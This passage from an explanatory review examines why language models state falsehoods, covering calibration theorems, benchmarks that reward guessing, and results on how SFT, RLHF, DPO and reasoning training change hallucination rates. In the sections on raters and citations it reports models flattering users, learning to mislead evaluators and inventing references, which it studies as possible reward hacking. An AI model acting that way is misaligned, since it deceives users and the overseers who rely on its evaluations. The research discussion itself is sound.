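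Choosing among samples might still correct some of those confident errors. At a temperature of 1, about 12% of Mistral 7B's new answers were right. If these right answers are spread over many questions, ten samples per question would often include a right one. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a probe could identify it.

Abstention requires less than this, because the model only has to detect that its answer is probably wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that is active just before the answer begins and separates later errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. They measured the separation only on questions the model answered, so the model gave false answers even though its internal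 states already contained some information that those answers were likely to be wrong.

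## Why do false statements survive the training?

Some false statements originate in pretraining. Later preference training could in principle remove many of them, but common tests reward a confident answer over an honest "I don't know", and the people who judge responses often do too.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a well-calibrated base model must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training text contains none. The proof applies to arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as where a particular person ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday.

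An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing indicates how many such facts the training text lacks. If 20% of the mentions in a large sample are of facts that appear only once, then about 20% of the mentions in further text of the same kind will be of facts missing from the sample. A calibrated model produces new statements about as often as real text does, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of those it produces are false. It is therefore wrong about 20% of the time when it states facts of this kind. *Innovation* (2026) likewise describes the hallucination rate as roughly equal to the share of facts missing from the training text.

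The model may have memorized the facts that appear once. They matter because their number shows how many others are missing.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact and that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. It does not explain why models invent references to research papers, because a published paper usually appears on several web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limits of the model itself may cause those errors.

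### Generating text is at least as hard as judging it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer prompts and can abstain. It compares generating a statement with judging whether it is valid.

Suppose a test contains statements that are half valid, taken from the training distribution, and half false, drawn at random from all plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem is

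$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is its error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

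The factor of 2 arises because each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but a model that wrongly accepts the statement generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If a calibrated model rejects valid statements, it must give the rejected group about the same total probability as the group has in real text. The few valid statements in the group each have a low probability, so most of the total must go to false ones.

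Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone whose birthday is not in the training text. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A base model that has learned to answer with a date, but has no information about this birthday, gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and its error rate on the test is 50%. With δ at zero, the theorem implies that at least 99.5% of the model's answers are false. The actual share is 364/365, or 99.7%.

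For many birthdays at once, the theorem leads back to facts that appear once. If N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that are the only mention of a birthday, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

With s at 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. The usual summary is therefore slightly too high when it puts the model's error rate on such questions at 20% or more. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, and they cite later experiments that largely confirm the relationship.

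The proof applies to any model that closely fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not the model is a transformer or writes one token at a time. Generating text another way would therefore not remove these errors if the model still had to match that distribution.

### What the theorem allows

The minimum applies to calibrated models, and preference training does not have to keep them calibrated. In the birthday example, we can compare the base model with two others, assuming that the training text always gives a date and that the person was not born on 1 January.

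| Model | Miscalibration (δ) | Minimum share of false answers | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every date the same probability | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 1 | None | 0% |
| Always says "1 January" | 1 | None | 100% |

The second model never states a falsehood and the third always does, yet they are equally miscalibrated. Losing calibration therefore allows a model to make fewer false statements but doesn't ensure that it will. Most of the miscalibration described in earlier sections was overconfidence, which is closer to the third model.

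Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system would not hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Anyone could build such a system, though it would not be very useful.

### Tests that reward guessing

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average. In general, with a penalty of L points, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 75% with a penalty of 3 points and zero with no penalty, so without a penalty any guess that might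 be right is worth making.

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues showed how this can discourage a useful safeguard. They asked four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. Each model then answered again with a consistency check, in which it wrote two answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a one-point penalty.

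| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy in every model. A developer who chose the more accurate version of each model would always reject the check.

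The same figures show that developers don't optimize for accuracy alone. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions even without the check, although it lost points by doing so.

Benchmark scores affect preference training only indirectly. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, so the incentive to guess influences the whole process. This is plausible, but their experiment measures how benchmarks reward a model, not how those rewards change it during training. The link to RLVR is more direct, because its usual reward follows the same rule as these benchmarks.

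Stating the penalty in the question did not solve the problem either. The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models averaged below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Preference training rewards responses that raters like, and raters may like agreement. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that five leading assistants were sycophantic across varied writing tasks. In Anthropic's public preference data, matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that both people and reward models sometimes chose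 a well-written response that agreed with a mistake over a correct one.

Sycophancy can produce a false statement even when the model has the right fact. Suppose a user mentions the wrong birth year for a scientist, and the reference model repeats it 20% of the time and gives the right year otherwise. If agreement earns an extra 0.2 points of reward and β is 0.1, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective repeats the mistake about 65% of the time. A user who asked the same question without suggesting a year would still get the right answer.

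Later work makes the role of the raters less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A simple count of agreeable responses therefore overstates how often raters reward falsehoods, because it includes cases where they preferred agreement with a true claim.

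Researchers also disagree about whether sycophancy begins with preference training. Perez and colleagues reported it in pretrained models, but a later test on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce the result. A comparison of 17 models found that alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it. Shapira and colleagues say that most of the evidence is observational and does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimization method.

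In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

### Confident and persuasive errors

Raters can also favour an answer because of how it sounds. Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to score confident responses higher, whether or not they are right. This fits a broader claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Such a preference puts an abstention at a disadvantage even when it is the best response the model could give.

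Persuasive false statements are a harder problem, because raters may accept them even when trying to reward accuracy. Suppose the reward is the share of raters who accept an answer, and they accept 90% of right answers, 50% of well-argued wrong ones and 20% of plainly wrong ones. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer against a well-argued wrong one by about 55, and the odds of a well-argued wrong answer against a plainly wrong one by about 20. The model is right more often, but a larger share of its remaining errors are well argued and therefore harder to detect.

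Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that models trained with human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the related idea that training might teach a model to make up references, because a fake reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't look it up.

The study used 900 questions on US case law, scientific literature and medicine. It followed Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final release. A response counted as fabricated if at least one citation was made up or did not support the claim. The table gives the estimated share of fabricated responses.

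| Models | Plain question | Question that asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After any stage of post-training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

A prompt that asked for a long answer but did not mention sources produced much less fabrication, so length alone does not explain the increase. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, because the last figure is 57.2% under the study's original procedure for checking citations.

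Several details weaken the case against preference training in particular. Base models rarely cite anything, so they produce few false citations. About 5% of responses from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from the final model. Fabrication rose mostly during SFT and then levelled off, although DPO did make citations more frequent.

Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions about real but obscure works, because an honest model could rarely recall them and a reward for looking well sourced would therefore have the largest effect there. The data did not support this. In a further test, a preference model trained only on surface features of citations chose the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations. A careless rater would therefore reward the behaviour, but the test does not show that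 the real raters did. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since a model that follows the instruction to cite sources might behave the same way. Settling the question would require training models with different rewards.

### Can an AI judge avoid these biases?

In constitutional training, developers could give the AI judge a written principle that favors admitting uncertainty over making an unsupported claim, which might counteract people's preference for confident answers. But in Bai and colleagues' original method, people still judged helpfulness, so their biases could affect the reward.

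A judge that follows a principle about honesty has to recognize which statements are false. If it learned from much the same web text as the model in training, it may lack the same facts or make the same mistakes. A single judge also repeats its mistakes across comparisons, so they don't average out.

AI judges have biases of their own. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* cites work in which these judges favoured longer responses, even ones with errors, and often marked fluent falsehoods as correct. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models that grade benchmarks may sometimes give credit for a bluff. Both sources discuss judges that grade answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about constitutional training.

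A judge can detect false answers much better when it has access to evidence. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested ways of detecting wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to questions about scientists. Methods that relied on the model's internal states or its uncertainty had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A method that compared the answer with full profiles of the two scientists involved reached 0.99. An AI judge's accuracy therefore likely depends more on whether it can look up the facts than on how its principles are worded.

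### Is hallucination inevitable after all?

Some researchers think better incentives could not remove hallucination. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match every computable function on every input, and *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) cites this result as support for the view that the transformer architecture makes hallucination inevitable.

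The proof covers any computable model, not just transformers. It also uses a different definition of hallucination, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes as any inconsistency between the model's output and the true function. By that standard, "I don't know" is also an error when an answer exists. *why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, replies that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Both claims can be true because no model can answer every question correctly, but a model can avoid stating a falsehood when it doesn't know the answer.

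### Errors when the model knows the facts

Many of the errors that Hu and colleagues found do not come from missing knowledge. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a question of this type might ask whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. They also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, to see whether the model knew it.

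| Model | Thinking setting | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both facts were known | Share of all wrong choices made despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| | Reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| | High | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |
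| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| | High | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |

Missing knowledge still mattered, since every model was wrong more often when it had failed at least one of the separate questions. Some correct answers to those questions may also have been lucky guesses. But when the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, so they could usually compare facts they were given.

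Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to frequent associations in the training text. Relativity and Einstein appear together so often that the association can outweigh the word "not". The researchers could not inspect the training text, however, and a simple version of this explanation failed. It predicted more errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, but models made fewer. They therefore suggest that specific associations, such as between a person and an award, mislead the models.

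The results limit the scope of Kalai and colleagues' account but do not refute it. It already includes errors by models that represent a problem badly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted it correctly. Hu and colleagues also did not test whether the model would have admitted doubt if given the option, since their questions asked it to choose one of two names.

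These errors would be difficult to fix by rewarding abstention alone, because the model would have to recognize that its choice was doubtful, and Hu and colleagues found that models often made such errors confidently. Even when they limited the test on Llama to questions where the model knew both facts, methods based on its uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59.

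## Do models state fewer falsehoods after preference training?

On some well-known tests, assistants give far fewer false answers than the base models they came from. But these comparisons usually measure the combined effect of all post-training, and a model can also lower its error rate by saying less. In experiments that isolate the preference stage, preference training sometimes reduced false statements and sometimes increased them.

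### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A fair test would ask a model the same questions in the same way before and after a single training stage. But a base model may not treat a question as a request for an answer, so researchers tend to give base models a prompt with several example questions and answers, while an instruct model gets only the question, in its chat format. Any difference in errors then reflects the prompts as well as the training.

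Changing the prompt alone can greatly reduce false answers. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and versions of it with further training on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. With six example questions and answers in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave a false answer 72% of the time. When the researchers replaced the examples with an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the same model, with unchanged parameters, gave a false answer 43% of the time.

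Longer replies are also more likely to contain an error. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. A reply with 5 claims then has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and a reply with 20 claims has a 64% chance. Lake and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 wrote replies roughly four to eleven times as long as its base model's. Counting replies with any error would make the chat version look much worse, even if each of its claims were just as reliable. Measuring the share of claims that are false avoids this problem, but users would still read more false claims in the longer replies.

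Abstention causes a different problem, because a model can state fewer falsehoods by answering fewer questions. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. After training, one version gets 40 right and 20 wrong and declines 40. Training has added no knowledge, but this version declines many of the questions the base model got wrong and none that it got right. Another version gets 20 right and 10 wrong and declines 70. It states the fewest falsehoods, but a third of its answers are wrong, the same share as for the first version, and it declines 20 questions that the base model got right.

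A useful comparison therefore reports how many questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) does this for several training methods. It also looks separately at questions that almost no method could answer correctly. On these questions, the number of wrong answers mainly shows how readily a model guesses, and models hallucinated heavily under the baseline methods.

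Many of the studies below use TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A base model that predicts web text well will repeat the myths found there, and a trained model can do better by learning to avoid popular answers. That is a real improvement, but it is little evidence of whether the model will invent a birth year for an obscure scientist. The test also includes questions that its designers picked because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When Ouyang and colleagues left those questions out, the trained models' advantage shrank by a couple of percentage points.

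### What InstructGPT gained and lost at each stage

In the most quoted result, raters found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's on tasks with a given source, such as summarizing a document. The drop may not be due to RLHF alone, because InstructGPT also went through SFT. People who quote the result usually omit the figure for the model that had only SFT, which OpenAI published in its announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The table there combines results for models of different sizes.

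| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT only | InstructGPT (SFT, then reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

OpenAI gives a figure of 17.2% for InstructGPT here and 21% in the paper, and does not explain the difference. By either figure, SFT cut made-up information by about four-fifths, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled what was left.

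One possible reason is that OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness when they compared responses for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The reward model therefore learned from comparisons in which raters could favor a response for a useful-looking detail even if they doubted that the detail was accurate.

Short outputs may be another reason for the SFT model's low hallucination rate. Raters marked each output as a whole, so a short one had fewer chances to include an invented detail. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model scored well partly because it wrote very short or broken text. If its summaries were also short, some of its low hallucination rate came from saying less, but we can't tell how much from the rates alone.

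On TruthfulQA, the two trained models rank in the opposite order. The paper reports how many answers were true and how many were both true and informative, so we can calculate the rest. The next table covers the 175-billion-parameter models. It includes both InstructGPT, for which OpenAI mixed some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to preserve other abilities, and a version trained with PPO alone after SFT.

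| Prompt | Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six examples | GPT-3 | 25% | 3% | 72% |
| | SFT | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| | SFT, then PPO | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| | InstructGPT | 69% | 2% | 29% |
| Six examples and the instruction | GPT-3 | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| | SFT | 21% | 65% | 15% |
| | SFT, then PPO | 59% | 36% | 6% |
| | InstructGPT | 32% | 30% | 39% |

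SFT, which used only examples, cut false answers by 23 percentage points but raised informative true answers by only 2. Nearly all of the improvement came from replies that were true but uninformative, including abstentions. PPO then nearly tripled the share of informative true answers. This is good evidence that preference training can reduce falsehoods without making a model evasive, at least on questions about common myths.

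When the prompt contained the instruction as well as the examples, the SFT model gave few false answers, but it gave a true and informative answer to only about a fifth of the questions, fewer than GPT-3 did. Adding the instruction raised InstructGPT's share of false answers from 29% to 39%. With the instruction but no examples, 18.5% of its answers were false. So even after training, the wording of the prompt can change the error rate by a factor of two.

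These results may make the trained models look more truthful than they are, because classifiers rather than people graded the answers in the table. Ouyang and colleagues also had people rate answers to TruthfulQA and describe the improvement over GPT-3 as "small but significant". But the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

Reinforcement learning therefore made the model better at resisting myths but worse at keeping to a source. This may be because raters can often recognize a myth at a glance but must check a summary against the document to find an unsupported detail. The study did not test this explanation.

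A third measure is SQuADv2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Models had to answer from the passage or reply "Not in background". Without examples, GPT-3 scored 64 out of 100, the SFT model 58, the PPO model 44 and InstructGPT 60. But the score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a short reference answer, so a model that replies in full sentences loses points even when it is right. With examples of the expected style, InstructGPT and GPT-3 both scored 70, and the PPO model scored 52. The scores don't show how often each model made up an answer to a question that had none.

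### Opposite results on TruthfulQA

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but was far better after post-training with RLHF. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other post-training stages. OpenAI also didn't check whether TruthfulQA questions had ended up in the post-training data. If they had, GPT-4 could have learned to avoid the myths in those questions and still have been prone to others.

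In the same report, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy. That result compares two finished products, so GPT-4's better pretraining could account for the whole difference.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found the opposite. It gave each model the TruthfulQA questions with four or five possible answers and counted how often the model picked the right one. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% after training with PPO or DPO, and SFT caused most of the drop. The paper is inconsistent about how serious this is, since a caption describes the same drop as slight. If 25% is a relative change, a model that began at 40% would end at 30%, not far above chance.

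The two results are compatible because the models and their training differed. Multiple choice also measures something different from writing an answer. A model has to pick an option, so it gets no credit for having learned to say "I don't know". In Ouyang and colleagues' results, the main benefit of SFT was that the model more often replied without making a false claim, which a multiple-choice test would miss.

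### Further DPO on finished assistants

In a more controlled experiment, reported in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) applied standard DPO to seven open instruct models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and compared each one with its earlier version. They call the earlier versions "base models", but these had already been through post-training. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of one extra round of DPO, not the difference between a base model and an assistant.

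The training data came from about 80,000 public comparisons of responses, some judged by people and some by models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each trained model's responses for factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any response below 5 as a hallucination. They tested the models on two sets of questions, one held back from the training data and the other from AlpacaEval, a public collection of 805 questions.

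| Model | Held-out questions, before DPO | After DPO | AlpacaEval, before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 4.4% | 6.2% |

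DPO raised the falsehood rate in five of the seven models on the held-out questions and in six of the seven on AlpacaEval. The average rate on the held-out questions hardly changed, from 22.0% to 22.1%, because Qwen3 8B improved so much. On AlpacaEval, the average rose from 3.5% to 4.5%.

Some of these differences could easily be chance. For Qwen2 7B on AlpacaEval, the change from 2.0% to 2.4% is about three more replies out of 805. For Llama 3.2 1B, the change from 11% to 15% is about 32 more replies, which is less likely to be chance, but the same model improved slightly on the held-out questions.

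GPT-4o-mini scored helpfulness separately. On the held-out questions, DPO raised the helpfulness scores of all seven models, including the five that hallucinated more. The training thus improved helpfulness, which the preference data favored, but did not automatically improve factual accuracy.

The labels seem to be a large part of the reason. When Chaduvula and colleagues reversed every comparison whose preferred response was the less factual one, ordinary DPO produced fewer hallucinations than with the original labels in all five models they tested. Four of the five hallucinated less than before DPO, and the fifth was almost unchanged. The same algorithm can therefore raise or lower the hallucination rate, depending on which responses are labelled as preferred, as we would expect from the three raters in the birth-year example.

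These effects may differ in size under ordinary preference training. The researchers added deliberately false responses generated with another model and adjusted the mix of true and false responses. Real preference data may contain fewer comparisons that favour a falsehood.

The hallucination rate is also a loose measure. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer given only the question, with no reference to check against, and was instructed not to be a harsh critic. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but in some cases it scored something other than factual accuracy. When one prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the DPO model complied, and GPT-4o-mini gave the reply 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal and unethical actions. Another version of the model mostly refused, and its reply got 9. A model that complies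 with more harmful requests can therefore appear to hallucinate more.

The hallucination rate depends even more on the choice of questions than on the training, so a single rate for a model means little without the questions used to measure it. Before DPO, Qwen2 7B had a rate of 18.2% on the held-out questions and 2.0% on the other set, and Qwen3 8B had rates of 42.4% and 1.7%. GPT-4o-mini rated about half of Qwen3 8B's replies to the held-out questions as inadequate in helpfulness, so the high rate there may come partly from poor or incomplete replies rather than from errors in what the model learned about the world.

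Chaduvula and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy at picking the single correct answer was 50.0% before further training, 37.1% after SFT and 47.2% after standard DPO. The loss from DPO is only 14 questions out of 500, and the model's score rose by half a percentage point after DPO under a second scoring method that allows several correct answers. The loss from SFT is much clearer and agrees with the results in *More RLHF, More Trust?*.

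Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *FLAME* that conventional post-training fails to make models more factual and often leads them to state more falsehoods. They found causes in both SFT and reinforcement learning. In SFT, the cause is that the example answers contain facts the model doesn't know, which matches what Gekhman and colleagues found in the experiment described earlier.

The Tülu 3 results from earlier sections also fit this pattern. Confident errors became more common at every stage, and fabricated citations increased mostly during SFT.

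SFT has a larger effect than preference training in most of the experiments that separate the stages, but the direction varies. SFT greatly reduced made-up information in InstructGPT and lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA in several open models. Preference training after SFT made InstructGPT less faithful to its sources but also less likely to repeat myths. An extra round of DPO slightly raised hallucination in most of the small models tested. These results don't support a general claim that preference training makes models more or less truthful.

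### A contrast with training for reasoning

Rewarding right answers rather than preferred ones may not reduce falsehoods. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report that models with extensive training in reasoning hallucinate more. In two of the six pairs of models they compared, one model had been through large-scale reinforcement learning, as with DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart DeepSeek-V3. In the other four, the reasoning model had learned by SFT to imitate long solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

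The reasoning models gave markedly more false answers on TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval. On TruthfulQA the models wrote out their answers, and HalluQA uses a similar method. HaluEval asks the model which of two answers to a question is correct, so a "hallucination" there is a wrong judgement about someone else's answer, which is not quite the same as stating a falsehood unprompted.

To find the cause, Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not. Most of the errors came from a false step in the written reasoning. The sample shows how DeepSeek-R1 fails when it does worse than DeepSeek-V3, but it excludes questions on which reasoning helped.

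They also offer a theory. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The variance of the training signal is then

$$p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\rVert^2$$

where y\* is a correct answer and the gradient describes how the parameters affect its probability. Li and Ng say that this variance is extremely high when p is small. The formula actually shrinks as p approaches zero, but the average signal shrinks faster, so the signal becomes very noisy relative to its average. If p is 1%, then 99 attempts in 100 teach the model nothing, and the typical deviation is about ten times the average.

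They also conclude that the model has to keep generating varied answers to find the rare right ones, and that many of these answers will be false. They add that if a model always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt earns 0, so training does not move it toward a different one.

The last point explains well why a confident error can survive this kind of training, but not why training would produce new errors. The argument about variety also fits poorly with the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning with automatic checks tends to concentrate probability on a few answers. A simpler explanation is that this reward, like most benchmarks, gives no credit for abstaining.

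The models in each pair also differ in more than reasoning training. The reasoning model isn't necessarily a further-trained copy of the instruct model, and four of the six reasoning models had no reinforcement learning of their own. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that current reasoning models can be less factual than ordinary assistants, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause.

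### Does constitutional training make models more factual?

No published comparison seems to isolate the effect of constitutional training on factual accuracy. Bai and colleagues' original principles targeted harm rather than accuracy, so their experiment would not have shown the effect of a principle about honesty, even if the model had stated fewer falsehoods.

A direct test would train two copies of one SFT model on the same prompts and the same pairs of responses. For one copy, an AI judge would choose between the responses using a constitution that includes principles on accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. For the other, the judge would use the same constitution without those principles. Researchers would then count each copy's right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Comparing Claude with another company's assistant can't isolate the effect of the principles, because the two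 also differ in pretraining and every later stage of training.

The nearest evidence comes from InstructGPT. OpenAI's written instructions told human raters to reward a willingness to admit uncertainty, much as a constitution might instruct an AI judge. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made the model hedge too much. A pumpkin hit by a high-speed cannonball would almost certainly be destroyed, but when asked what would happen, InstructGPT said that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in.

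The hedging did not prevent falsehoods when the question contained a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT first wrote that there was no clear answer, then that "some experts" believe eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. It added only later that no scientific evidence supported any of these theories. The researchers think this happened because few training prompts contained false premises.

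These two examples are hand-picked, and human raters may judge differently from an AI. Still, the examples show how a written principle could change the tone of answers without changing which claims a model makes up. A judge that rewards hedging in general does not train the model to hedge more on claims it is more likely to get wrong.

### How many false answers remain

Current assistants still give many wrong answers to hard factual questions. The previous section gave Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results for four leading models of late 2025. We can also use the shares of right and wrong answers to calculate how often each model abstained and how often it was right when it answered.

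| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave nearly as few wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro and far fewer than GPT-5. The other columns show that it did so by declining a third of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined, and it made few errors mostly because it answered more questions correctly.

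With the consistency check described in the previous section, the share of each model's answers that were wrong fell to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5.

SimpleQA is a hard test, and an assistant will make far fewer factual errors when helping someone rewrite an email. Slightly newer models had lower error rates on Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists, between 3% and 11% with the most reasoning. But those questions offered only two names, so a random guess would have been right half the time.

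Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the figures do not rank current models. The tests also compared finished systems, which differ in size, pretraining data and every stage of post-training. Gemini 3 Pro's lead could come entirely from pretraining, and Claude's greater readiness to decline could come from SFT, preference training or both.

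## Can other rewards or decoding rules reduce what remains?

Suppose an assistant answers 100 hard questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets 50 wrong. A remedy could increase the number of right answers by supplying missing facts or helping the model use facts it already has. It could also make the model decline some questions it would have got wrong, or keep the same answers and lower the stated confidence to 50%. These last two changes protect users but don't increase the number of right answers.

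### Correcting the preference data

In the experiments by Chaduvula and colleagues, ordinary DPO often made models hallucinate more, partly because some preferred responses were less accurate than the rejected ones. Their remedy, factuality-aware DPO, gives each response a label h, which is 0 if the response is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If only the preferred response contains a hallucination, the software swaps the two. It then uses the loss

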